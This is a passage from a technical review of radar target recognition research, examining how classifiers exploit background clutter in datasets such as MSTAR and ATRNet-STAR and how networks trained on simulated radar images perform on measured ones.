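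The method still needs something to put in place of a missing region. Li and colleagues used faint noise and found that neither noise nor zeros brings a network's score for every type down to zero. They therefore reported each region's share of the total, not its absolute value. A share of 36 percent is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't mean that accuracy will fall by 36 points on new ground.

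They also looked for the property of the clutter that the networks had learned, and tested the signal-to-clutter ratio

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean brightness of the target / mean brightness of the clutter),

which is in decibels. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor changes both means equally and leaves the ratio as it was, so evening out the brightness of whole chips doesn't remove this cue. The average ratio differs from type to type, and the differences are nearly the same in the training and test sets. For the four types with the lowest ratios, A-ConvNet's target region even had a negative contribution, meaning that the network did better when noise covered the vehicle.

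To find out whether this ratio caused the reliance on clutter, Li and colleagues removed it. They multiplied the clutter in each chip by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20),

where SCR′ is a new ratio drawn at random between 11 and 14 decibels. A chip with a ratio of 17 that draws 12, for example, has its clutter brightened by a factor of 1.8. After this treatment the ratio no longer distinguished the types, and the networks relied less on clutter. The larger ones still relied on it to a considerable degree. Scaling the clutter doesn't change its texture, so Li and colleagues concluded that large networks can memorize the texture of each type's ground as well. This is good evidence about cause, because they changed one property and left the others alone, much as Ross and colleagues had proposed in 1995 for testing features.

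Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), however, report in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* that their MSTAR network used only information from the target, not clutter. They relied on heatmaps, including ones from Grad-CAM, which Heiligers and Huizing had used to find reliance on clutter for six target types. Both findings could be correct for the networks studied, since the share of clutter varied so much among the eight networks that Li and colleagues tested.

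A heatmap is weak evidence that something plays no role in a network's answer. If a network responds to the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings, the heatmap may highlight the vehicle even though the answer still depends on how bright the grass is. Replacing the grass and counting the errors is a more direct check. Peng and colleagues tested six ordinary networks this way, and all six lost at least 47 points of accuracy.

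### Repairs

The simplest fix is to remove the ground from the images by segmentation. Zhou and colleagues did this before training their network, and reported that it performed well despite large changes in depression angle and on other versions of the vehicles. Heiligers and Huizing also recommended training on segmented vehicles.

Good outlines are hard to get in practice, though. Peng and colleagues point out that the precise ones for MSTAR come from models of known vehicles, so a user would have to identify the vehicle before choosing a model. Software that works from the image alone can fail when the images change. In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary network on simulated chips and tested it on real ones. It scored 93.8 percent on whole chips but only 70.1 percent when segmentation had removed the clutter from both sets. When they also changed the clutter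 in the test chips, the scores were 87.7 and 58.8 percent. The segmentation had removed parts of the faintest vehicles, which no later stage could recover. In this experiment, segmentation lowered accuracy far more than changing the clutter did.

Another approach keeps the ground in the image but prevents the classifier from using it to identify the vehicle. Geng and colleagues pasted other clutter around the vehicles during training, so that no vehicle type always appeared in the same field. This approximates, with less effort, what a test crew could have done by moving the vehicles between passes.

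Peng and colleagues went a step further with a contrastive method, which trains a network on pairs of images that differ only in what it should ignore. They started with a network that already did well on MSTAR. For each training chip x they made a partner x′ with the same vehicle and shadow, but with noise or, less often, nothing in place of the clutter. The network then learned to minimize

½[E(x) + E(x′)] + D(x, x′),

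where E is the usual penalty for a wrong label and D measures how far apart the network's internal features are for the two pictures. D gives the most weight to the features that change most when the clutter changes, so training works hardest on those. The next table shows accuracy on the ordinary test, and how many points each network lost when Peng and colleagues replaced the clutter with real clutter from elsewhere or lowered the signal-to-clutter ratio by 3 decibels, which makes the clutter about 41 percent brighter. Each cell gives the figure before and after the repair.

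| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Loss with other clutter | Loss with brighter clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9 → 98.0 | 47.6 → 0.9 | 50.8 → 4.8 |
| AM-CNN | 97.7 → 97.6 | 48.9 → 0.5 | 34.6 → 3.4 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0 → 96.5 | 69.7 → −0.1 | 72.7 → 2.1 |
| ResNet18 | 98.4 → 97.1 | 56.7 → 1.1 | 51.0 → 17.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1 → 95.5 | 72.7 → 4.8 | 68.4 → 19.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0 → 97.8 | 64.8 → 3.7 | 54.4 → 21.5 |

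The repair nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy from swapped clutter, even though the networks had never seen real swapped clutter in training. The clutter's share of the decision fell from 24–44 percent to below 9 percent. Accuracy on the standard test barely changed, but it fell slightly in five of the six cases, so anyone choosing networks by that test would have rejected the repaired version in those five.

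The last column shows that three of the repaired networks still lost 17 to 22 points when the same ground became brighter, a change that rain or a different soil could easily cause. Jang and colleagues examined the features of a network trained with this method and found strong responses remaining in the clutter region. Their own design uses outlines only during training, to teach the network to reduce its response to clutter while preserving its response to the vehicle and its shadow.

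Dong and colleagues took an approach from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. They treat the background as something that affects the network's answer without determining what the vehicle is. They add a module that learns a weight for each of the network's internal features and is meant to give large weights to features of the vehicle and small ones to features of the ground. They call it a regularizer, which means anything added to training to discourage unwanted solutions. It can be attached to existing networks, and they report that it raises accuracy on MSTAR.

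That gain on the ordinary MSTAR test doesn't show that the network has stopped relying on the ground, because recognizing the ground also raises the score. The swapped-clutter test of Peng and colleagues is much better evidence, because a network that depends on the original grass must fail it.

Even good results on the swapped chips can't show that a repaired network would work elsewhere, because the new clutter came from the same radar that recorded the vehicles. The swapped chips are also collages, made by cutting out a vehicle and its shadow and pasting them into another scene. The repaired networks had trained on collages made the same way and the unrepaired ones had not, so some of the improvement may come from training on cut edges. One could check this by pasting each cut-out vehicle back onto its own ground. If an unrepaired network also did worse on these chips than on the originals,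 the edges would be part of the problem.

A bigger limitation is that the version of the test Peng and colleagues used has only one vehicle of each type. A network that ignores the grass can still learn that vehicle's dents and attached equipment. These are also shortcuts, because they identify the type on the test range but not in an army that owns hundreds of T-72s. Treating the background can't remove them, and a test can't reveal them if it uses the same ten vehicles. Li and colleagues concluded that a dataset as small as MSTAR can't adequately represent how targets and backgrounds vary, even with its bias reduced.

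Researchers also knew all the test images in advance. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list this among MSTAR's weaknesses, along with its background correlation. They counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended tests in the literature, so a researcher with a new fix could choose whichever version suited it.

The repairs need a second recording of the same types of vehicle on other ground. Cranfield University in Britain built a small one indoors. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and criticized MSTAR. The dataset contains radar images of three model vehicles about 1.5 meters long, recorded in three sessions with different laboratory backgrounds, and the training and test images come from different sessions. In the 2021 masking study, adding randomly altered copies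 of the training images raised the network's score by less than 3 points on MSTAR and by 14 points on the Cranfield set, from 78.5 to 92.5 percent. However, the Cranfield copies also had added noise, and turret positions as well as backgrounds differed between the Cranfield training and test images. The models are mostly hard plastic, which reflects radar less clearly than a real tank does.

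## ATRNet-STAR: whether newer data and larger models remove the shortcut

The Cranfield set has only three model vehicles, and a thorough test on new ground needs many real ones recorded in several places. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dataset, first released as NUDT4MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, intend it to replace MSTAR, which by their count more than half of SAR recognition studies still use.

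### A replacement for MSTAR

Liu and colleagues criticize MSTAR for its "pseudo-correlation between target and background", and wanted more varied scenes and viewing angles.

For the new dataset, a drone flew around each scene at heights of 120 to 400 meters, mostly at night. It recorded 13 types of car, 8 of bus and van, 15 of truck and 4 of special-purpose vehicle, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The radar used two frequency bands, X (the MSTAR band) and the higher Ku, and four polarizations, which differ in the orientation of the radio waves it sends and receives. The sandstone and bare soil scenes are open, but in the city, factory and woodland scenes, buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or cause layover. Liu and colleagues also shifted each vehicle away from the center of its chip by a random amount.

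The 194,324 images in ATRNet-STAR include every picture twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, as Shaya points out. The version Shaya used has 97,375 chips.

The official benchmark divides these chips in several ways. The standard split, SOC-40, randomly assigns 70 percent of them to the training set and the rest to the test set. In the scene-change split, the training set contains the 19,584 chips from sandstone and bare soil, and the test set contains the 77,791 from the city, factory and woodland.

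Adding scenes doesn't remove a shortcut if each type of vehicle still has its own patch of ground within each scene. Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles around in the city and factory scenes, but acknowledge that they did so infrequently because of time and cost. All 40 types appear in three of the scenes and only 11 in the other two, which makes 142 combinations of type and scene. If each type otherwise stayed in one place per scene, a network would need to learn only 142 patches of ground to identify the vehicles, plus some more for those that moved.

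The random split also puts the same patches of ground in both sets. The sandstone scene has 15,360 chips, which equals 40 types × 4 depression angles × 12 directions × 2 bands × 4 polarizations. So each view of a vehicle in each band produced four chips of the same ground, one per polarization. If one of the four is in the test set, the chance that the other three are too is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so about 97 percent of test chips have at least one of the other three in the training set.

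### Hiding the vehicle again

Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, on four kinds of input. The "vehicle" is everything inside an 80-pixel-wide square centered on the vehicle, and the "background" is everything outside it. The table shows the share of chips that the network classified correctly. Guessing would get 2.5 percent.

| What the network received | Standard split | Unused chips from the training scenes | New scenes |
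|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the square with the vehicle | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the area outside the square | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the position of the square | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

The last two columns come from networks trained on the scene-change split.

On the standard split, the network identified almost two-thirds of the vehicles without seeing them, so the newer dataset also has a shortcut. The comparable figure for MSTAR was 73.3 percent, where guessing would get 10 percent. We can't tell from these figures which dataset has the stronger shortcut, because the number of vehicle types differs and Shaya hid 56 percent of each MSTAR chip but only about 39 percent of each ATRNet-STAR chip.

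Covering the vehicle could have introduced a new cue. The vehicles are off center, so the black square's position varies from chip to chip and could help identify types that tended to be nearer one edge. Shaya therefore trained a network on only a map of the pixels the square covered. It scored 5.2 percent, about twice the rate of guessing, so position helps a little but can't explain the 63.3 percent. The squares were all the same size, so they couldn't reveal the vehicle's size.

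Shadows could still affect the background score under this control. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a truck 3 meters high casts a shadow about 11 meters long. If each pixel covers about as much ground as the radar's resolution, 12 to 15 centimeters, the square reaches only 5 or 6 meters from its center. Part of the shadow, whose length depends on the truck's height, would then lie in what Shaya counts as background. At 60 degrees the same shadow is less than 2 meters long, and the square would probably hide it. Scoring the background separately for the 60-degree chips would show how much the shadows matter.

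### New scenes

Including the ground lowered accuracy in new scenes. The network trained on whole chips scored 22.8 percent there, while the network trained on the square alone scored 8 points higher and did better in each of the three scenes. The background-only network fell from 75.6 percent on unused chips from the training scenes to 6.9 percent in the new ones, barely above the accuracy obtainable from the square's position alone.

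Hiding something that a network ignores shouldn't help it, so the gain from hiding the ground suggests that a network trained on whole chips uses the ground. This is better evidence than the background-only scores, but it isn't conclusive, because a bright building at the edge of a chip could also confuse a network that had never relied on the ground.

Most of the loss in new scenes remained even with the surroundings hidden. The network that received only the square dropped from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. Trees and buildings that hide or overlap the vehicles probably caused some of that drop. The ground may still have contributed, because the median box around a vehicle is 45 by 45 pixels, less than a third of the square's area. The "vehicle alone" input therefore still includes a lot of ground, and a tighter mask might give a higher score in new scenes.

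Liu and colleagues had already suspected background interference, based on the scores of ten networks on the same split. On whole chips without phase information, HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it, did best on new scenes, with 33.6 percent. SARATR-X, the top network on the standard split, scored about 7 points more than HDANet's 89.1 percent there, but 19.5 percent on new scenes.

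Liu and colleagues also provide splits that change the radar band or polarization, on which ConvNeXt scored 88.4 and 83.1 percent. These splits are much easier, perhaps partly because the vehicles are on the same ground in the training and test sets. Shaya's controls would be worth running on them too.

### A network that had studied radar images

SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. To build it, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) took a network already trained on photographs and trained it further on 186,600 unlabeled radar images from 14 datasets, having it predict hidden parts of each image.

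Predicting raw pixels would have meant predicting speckle, which is random. The network instead predicted edges, using

G = log(M₁ / M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the mean brightness of the areas on opposite sides of a pixel. Averaging over an area reduces speckle, and multiplying all the brightness values by the same factor leaves G unchanged.

Li and colleagues attributed MSTAR's background bias to the link between vehicle types and the places where they were recorded, which is partly why they wanted a wider range of scenes in the training data. But the unlabeled images can't remove that link. When a user later trains the model on labeled MSTAR chips, each label still comes with its own background, and the model can learn to associate the two.

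Shaya adapted the public version of SARATR-X to both datasets and repeated the tests.

| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, vehicle hidden | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR standard split, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR standard split, vehicle hidden | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes, whole chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, square with the vehicle | 26.1% | 30.8% |

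With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt, and it did so in all three training runs on each dataset. Their scores on whole chips were nearly equal. The test shows that SARATR-X can get more out of the background when it has nothing else to use. Shaya goes further and concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. On the new scenes, hiding the surroundings raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8, which offers some support for that conclusion, but the difference is small.

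The MSTAR result is also harder to interpret than the ATRNet-STAR result, because SARATR-X's unlabeled training images included 14,577 from MSTAR, nearly the whole public set. The model had therefore probably already trained on the test chips' backgrounds. ATRNet-STAR was not among the 14 datasets, and the difference there was still 4.2 points.

Shaya suggests that the difference may arise because a network that learns to fill in missing parts of radar images has to model terrain well, and terrain distinguishes the types within a single collection. Shaya says this is untested. The comparison couldn't have tested it, because the two networks differ in design as well as in training. It would be better to compare SARATR-X, which uses a design called HiViT, with a HiViT network trained only on photographs. Liu and colleagues already include one in their benchmark.

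Radar training also seems to help a network locate the vehicle. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) tried to separate vehicles from clutter without giving the software any outlines. On the standard ATRNet-STAR split, one existing method reached an average overlap of 32.2 percent with the real vehicle regions when it used SARATR-X's features, and 16.5 percent with features from a model trained on photographs. The paper's own method reached 36.8 percent. SARATR-X may well represent both the vehicle and the ground better than the other model does, but ordinary training on labeled chips does not direct it to use one rather than the other.

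SARATR-X didn't solve the problem of new scenes in either set of experiments. On new scenes, it scored 3 points higher than ConvNeXt in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 6 points lower in Shaya's, so the ranking seems to depend on the training method.

### The models of 2026

Newer models do better in new scenes. In *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) took DINOv2, a model trained on photographs, and trained it further on 367,285 unlabeled radar images. Part of the training penalizes the network when its features for the same spot differ between two copies of an image with different brightness and artificial speckle. The resulting model correctly classified 48.3 percent of the vehicles in the scene-change test. It scored 49.3 percent in the factory scene, 48.9 in the city and 35.0 in woodland. AFRL-DINOv2, an earlier radar version of the same photograph model, scored 47.6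 percent overall.

That is more than twice Shaya's 22.8 percent on whole chips, and well above the 30.8 percent with the surroundings hidden. However, the scenes weren't entirely new to this model. Its unlabeled training images included the 68,091 training chips of the standard split, which come from the same pool of 97,375 as the scene-change split. The scene-change split uses only 19,584 chips from that pool for training, so at least 48,507 of the 68,091 must be in its test set. Because the standard split is random, the number is probably about 54,000, or 70 percent of the test set.

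Wu and colleagues write that they kept test images out of this stage, which can be true of the standard split's test set but not of the scene-change test. The model didn't have the labels, so it couldn't simply memorize the answers, but it could still learn what factories and city streets look like on radar. A system sent to an unfamiliar place couldn't do that beforehand. The 48.3 percent is therefore a fair estimate for a user who has plenty of unlabeled images of the area, and probably too high for one who has none. How much AFRL-DINOv2's similar score adds to the evidence depends on whether that model also trained on those scenes.

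Wu and colleagues also show heatmaps for two chips, both focused on the vehicle, and suggest that the model suppresses background interference. Heatmaps are weak evidence for this, as the MSTAR studies found. A background-only test would be easy to add.

In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave the network a new target to predict, which combines edges and other structure at six scales, with weights that the network learns. They chose it to be stable under speckle and useful for tasks that depend on details of different sizes. Neither property makes a network less likely to learn features of the ground, since a field's texture is also structure.

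Wu and colleagues report that this model scored 98.4 percent on a random split called SOC-50, the highest score in their comparison, while their own model scored 96.7. SOC-50 adds MSTAR's ten military vehicles to the 40 civilian ones. The MSTAR images come from a different radar with about half the resolution, so a network could distinguish military from civilian vehicles by image quality. This makes high scores on SOC-50 even harder to interpret than those on the standard split.

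### Depression angle with a fixed number of images

A new depression angle also lowers accuracy. Adding images from a second angle usually enlarges the training set too, so researchers can't tell whether the second angle or the extra images helped. Shaya gave every network 230 chips of each vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles. Shaya trained on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of the four angles and tested each combination at every angle it left out.

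The average scores of 57, 39 and 26 percent at gaps of 15, 30 and 45 degrees hardly depended on the number of training angles. At a 15-degree gap, networks trained at one, two and three angles averaged 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 percent. Training on both sides of the test angle also made little difference. Tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent, and one trained at 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3. One trained at 15 and 30 degrees scored only 63.9, because half of its training images came from an angle farther from the test angle. Shaya notes that this might change with much more data at every angle.

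The averages also cover a wide range of scores, from 36.7 to 72.5 percent at a 15-degree gap. Networks did well when trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, or the reverse, but none scored above 41.6 percent at 60 degrees. Shaya suggests, again without testing it, that shadows, layover and the brightest reflecting parts all change fastest at steep angles. But shadow length changes fastest at shallow angles. A car 1.5 meters high casts a shadow of 5.6 meters at 15 degrees, 2.6 at 30, 1.5 at 45 and 0.9 at 60.

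Layover fits the results better. In an image projected onto flat ground, a point at height h appears closer to the radar by

h × tan θ

where θ is the depression angle. For the car's roof, that is 0.4 meters at 15 degrees, 0.9 at 30, 1.5 at 45 and 2.6 at 60. The largest step is the last one, where the networks had the most trouble.

How much a gap lowers performance also depends on the network and its training data. The next table compares three networks that learned the labels only from images at 15 degrees.

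| Network | Labeled images per type | Tested at 30° | At 45° | At 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, Shaya | 230 | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues | about 610 | 63.2% | 45.1% | 21.3% |
| XuanJian-DINOSAR, Wu and colleagues | about 610 | 79.9% | 74.4% | 59.6% |

With more than twice as many images, ConvNeXt did better at 30 degrees but no better at 60. XuanJian-DINOSAR lost far less at every step. Its unlabeled training images covered all four angles, so it had the same advantage here as in the scene test. Developers could often have this advantage too, since unlabeled images from other angles are much easier to get than labeled ones.

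The user knows the depression angle in advance, but not the type of vehicle. Shaya suggests that software should compare this angle with the nearest one on file for each type and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This is especially important when the files cover some types better than others, because Shaya found that networks then tend to mislabel the missing vehicles as known ones.

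### What Shaya wants papers to report

Shaya proposes that every paper on SAR recognition give three things along with its accuracy figures:

- the accuracy with only the background and with only the target, and the size of the mask
- the accuracy from the position of the mask alone, if the vehicles are off center
- for results at new angles, the gap to the nearest training angle, and whether the number of training images stayed the same

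The background and target tests require two extra training runs per experiment, which is much less work than collecting new data. They would have revealed the shortcut in ATRNet-STAR before other groups began to use its standard split as a benchmark.

The evidence behind the proposal comes from one researcher, though the code is public. Shaya used one training recipe for each of the two main networks and didn't search for better settings. A different recipe could change the gap between them. The repeated runs show how much the scores vary with the random starting point of training, but not how they would vary with other vehicles or scenes. Filling the hidden area with zeros also makes an unnatural image. Shaya limited this problem by masking the training and test chips the same way and adjusting the contrast using only the visible pixels.

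But each masked score then comes from a network that was never trained on whole chips. Peng and colleagues avoided this on MSTAR by training on whole chips and replacing the clutter only in the test chips. The same test on ATRNet-STAR would need no extra training and could use the dataset's own bounding boxes and five kinds of ground.

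## Training on simulated radar images

A simulator can place every vehicle on every patch of ground, which test crews rarely have time to do. Simulation may also be the only source of training images for some vehicles. In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) call it nearly impossible to record radar images of particular foreign tanks or aircraft. Engineers without drawings of such a vehicle can still build a three-dimensional computer model of it from photographs and video. Software can then calculate correctly labeled radar images of the vehicle from any angle, with the turret turned or the fuel drums removed.

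### From a computer model to a radar image

Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compare two simulators from the French company Scalian DS, called MOCEM and Salsa. Both start with a vehicle's surface as a mesh of flat facets, each with a material that determines how well it reflects radar. Salsa sends virtual rays toward the vehicle, follows each one through up to five bounces, and calculates the wave that comes back. Echoes that fall in the same pixel add up as waves, which in simplified form gives

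s = Σ aₖ e^(−2πi Lₖ/λ)

where aₖ is the strength of echo k, Lₖ is the length of its whole path out and back, and λ is the wavelength. The size of s gives the pixel's brightness.

The wavelength of the MSTAR radar was about 3 centimeters. If a hatch on the vehicle model is 7.5 millimeters too close to the radar, the signal's round trip is 15 millimeters shorter, or half a wavelength. Two equal echoes that should have added together then cancel, so an error that nobody would notice in a photograph removes a bright point from the simulated radar image.

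MOCEM searches the mesh for shapes that reflect strongly, such as plates and corners, and applies a formula to each. Both simulators then blur the result to the real radar's resolution and add noise.

Simulated images leave out some details of real ones. Both programs treat radar waves largely as rays, because an exact solution would take too long. They also calculate the image from a single viewpoint, although a real radar collects echoes along a stretch of its flight path. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* lists other simplifications in its own simulated images. The ground has none of the slopes, rocks, plants or different soils of a real field, and the vehicles have no dents or dirt.

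### SAMPLE and the cost of simulated training

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE in 2019 to help researchers study these differences. It pairs measured images from the MSTAR collection with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. The laboratory's engineers adjusted the hatches and equipment on computer models from the MSTAR program to match photographs from the original collection. The public part has 1,345 pairs covering ten vehicle types, but only 70 of the 360 degrees of aspect angle. In the usual test, a network trains on 806 simulated images at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and classifies 539 measured images at 17 degrees.

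Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score almost perfectly when tested on images taken at similar angles. When Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network on simulated images alone, it averaged 63.8 percent on measured ones, according to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022). Methods that use some measured images to make simulated ones more realistic have reached almost 95 percent. Simply mixing measured and simulated images is less reliable, and Banas, Tactac and colleagues write that differences between them have hampered attempts to do so.

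The drop from nearly 100 to 64 percent probably overstates the harm from training on simulated images. A network trained on measured MSTAR images can use the ground around a vehicle to identify it. Shaya's network identified 73 percent of the vehicles this way when the vehicles were hidden. A network trained only on simulated images has had no chance to learn which ground goes with which vehicle. As the simulated share of a training set rises, the network therefore loses this shortcut as well as realistic images of vehicles. Testing every mixture on vehicles pasted onto unfamiliar ground would more fairly measure the harm from losing the realistic images.

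### Better training and an easier test

Inkawhich and colleagues raised the score with general methods for making networks less sensitive to small changes. They added random noise to the images and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also used label smoothing, which discourages full confidence in any answer, and adversarial training, which alters each image slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible. Averaging several networks brought the best combinations to almost 95 percent.

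But SAMPLE's developers had shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart. A user couldn't do this without already knowing what the vehicle was. Camus and colleagues undid the shifts and added measured images of other T-72s and BMP-2s, vehicles that the computer models didn't match. The table shows averages for single networks, all trained on SAMPLE's simulated images. In the last column, the training images were also shifted randomly by a few pixels.

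| Added to training | Original test | Harder test | Harder test, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 47.8% |
| Noise, dropout | 88.3% | 46.9% | 56.3% |
| Noise, dropout, label smoothing | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% |
| Noise, dropout, adversarial training | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% |

Someone choosing a method by the original test would have picked label smoothing, which scored 11 points lower than adversarial training in the last column. Because Camus and colleagues changed the alignment and the vehicles at the same time, the table doesn't show how much each change lowered the scores.

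Preprocessing also affects results. In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher (2023) compared more than thirty networks and six kinds of preprocessing on SAMPLE, training each combination 100 times. Rescaling the brightness alone usually gave worse results than clipping the brightest pixels or reducing brightness to a few levels. Kreucher's explanation is that radar brightness varies by a factor of 10,000 or more, so a few very bright pixels dominate the training.

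The method that reduces brightness to a few levels also keeps only the 400 brightest of a chip's 16,384 pixels. Most of those should be on the vehicle, so the method removes nearly all the simulated ground. Applying the same brightness levels to every pixel would show which of the two changes helps. *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled* (Scarnati and Lewis, 2019) found that combining brightness levels with speckle removal and clutter transfer helped, but it is also unclear which of those steps made the difference.

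IRASNet, a network that Jang and colleagues built to suppress clutter, reached 97.4 percent on the original SAMPLE test. It is also trained to produce features that a second network can't use to distinguish simulated images from altered copies of them. ResNet18, an ordinary network, scored 96.3 percent when trained with the same altered copies. The difference is about six of the 539 test images, so most of the improvement over 64 percent probably doesn't depend on IRASNet's design.

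### Ordinary models and the full MSTAR test

Military users will seldom have a model that exactly matches the vehicle in a radar image. To test this more realistic case, Camus and colleagues took ten vehicle models from the internet and simulated radar images of them with MOCEM. The bulldozer model was 25 centimeters too wide and had its blade raised, and a wooden log on the anti-aircraft gun reflected like metal. The methods from SAMPLE reached at most 54.5 percent accuracy on the measured MSTAR images, which cover all aspect angles. Camus and colleagues raised this to 75.3 percent by combining adversarial training with random changes to the resolution, noise, ground brightness and vehicle position.

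The same group reported the newest results in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026). Salsa produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, while MOCEM took two weeks on two personal computers to produce the same number in 2022. All the networks in the next table trained only on simulated images.

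| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM, 2022 | 75.3% |
| MOCEM, 2025 | 80.6% |
| Salsa, 2025 | 86.4% |
| MOCEM and Salsa, 2025 | 87.9% |
| Salsa with nine ground surfaces, 2026 | 87% |

These scores are still well below the 99 percent that networks reach after training on measured images, but those networks were tested on the same individual vehicles, on the same ground, as in training. In 2022, Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images with only one T-72 in the training set. It averaged 93.4 percent on that tank and 71.6 percent on the other T-72s. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80.5 to 67.7 percent. Their simulation-trained system scored 77.2 percent on the T-72s and 80.2 percent on the BMP-2s, better than the measured-image network did on vehicles it had not seen. The comparison covers only two vehicle types, and the two systems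 also differed in network design and training method.

### Simulator artifacts or too little variation

An artifact in simulated images can be a shortcut if it is tied to one vehicle type, but not if it looks the same in every image, because then it doesn't help to tell the types apart. In the 2022 simulations, the BTR-60's spoilers were too high, which created bright echoes missing from the measured images. With only one vehicle model per type, such a mistake predicts the label perfectly in training but fails on a real vehicle.

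The known modeling errors don't explain the network's scores well. They could account for its 59 percent on the BTR-60, but it scored 82 percent on the badly modeled bulldozer and only 48 percent on the BRDM-2, for which Camus and colleagues list no mistakes.

Jang and colleagues think networks learn clutter patterns specific to simulated images. But SAMPLE uses the same kind of rough surface throughout, so its ground should carry little information about vehicle type. When the clutter was swapped, an ordinary network trained on simulated images lost only 6 points, while the networks Peng and colleagues had trained on measured chips lost at least 47. The two experiments used different vehicles and angles, but the gap is large enough to suggest that simulation removed much of the ground shortcut.

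Recognition suffered far more when the ground was brighter than when it was a different kind of ground. The table compares IRASNet with three other methods, all trained on simulated images. CFA is the contrastive fix by Peng and colleagues, and IRASNet builds on DANN. The second column shows the estimated share of each decision that depends on clutter.

| Method | Clutter's share | Measured images | Other clutter | Clutter 41% brighter |
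|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 36% | 91.5% | 86.5% | 64.5% |
| CFA | 28% | 86.2% | 84.7% | 45.1% |
| HDANet | 20% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 62.5% |
| IRASNet | 6% | 96.0% | 93.4% | 70.4% |

IRASNet relied on clutter much less than DANN did but lost almost as much when the clutter became brighter, 26 points compared with DANN's 27. The loss is therefore probably not due to a shortcut. Brighter ground makes the faint parts of a vehicle harder to pick out, which would hurt even a network that used only the vehicle.

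Camus and colleagues found a similar effect in 2022. One of their simpler networks scored 43.1 percent when the simulated ground was about as bright as MSTAR's, and 25.5 percent when it was 5 decibels darker. The ground was equally bright for every vehicle type, so its brightness alone couldn't identify the type. When they varied the ground, noise and resolution at random, the score rose to 50.5 percent. This is good evidence that a lack of variation in the simulated images explains part of the gap.

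The 2026 experiments isolate one such variation, in the waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Networks trained without these bounces scored 77.9 percent on measured images, and networks trained with a flat ground scored 79.4 percent. With rough ground, the score ranged from 82.3 to 86.4 percent depending on the surface. Camus and colleagues then tested the networks on simulated images altered to be harder to classify. Accuracy averaged 93.0 percent on the kind of ground used in training and about 3.7 points less on other kinds. Training on all nine surfaces removed this loss, but the network still got about 13 percent of the measured images wrong, so ground roughness can't be the only problem.

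The 2025 comparison of MOCEM and Salsa is harder to interpret. Both simulators used the same vehicle models, yet their scores differed by 5.8 points. MOCEM may leave out useful details or add misleading ones that the network learns. The mistakes of the network trained on both are somewhat reassuring. It called 20 percent of the T-72 images T-62s, and a network that uses the vehicle's shape would be likely to confuse those two tanks because they look much alike.

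A better test for simulator artifacts would be to train a network on MOCEM images and test it on Salsa images of the same models at the same angles. The vehicles and their modeling errors would be identical, so any drop in accuracy compared with new MOCEM images would come from the simulators. Camus and colleagues already have both sets of images but compared them only through scores on measured data. A second test could keep the simulator and use another engineer's model of each vehicle. If accuracy fell sharply, the network would have relied on details of the first model. Training on several models of each type would then help by adding variation and by preventing one model's mistakes from becoming a cue for its type.

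SAMPLE's pairs would allow a third test. Researchers could cut out each vehicle with its shadow and make four images from each pair, placing the simulated or measured vehicle on simulated or measured ground. They could then test a network trained on simulated images and measure how much accuracy it loses when the vehicle, the ground or both are replaced with measured versions. All four images would need the same cutting and pasting, so that the cut edges don't affect the comparison.

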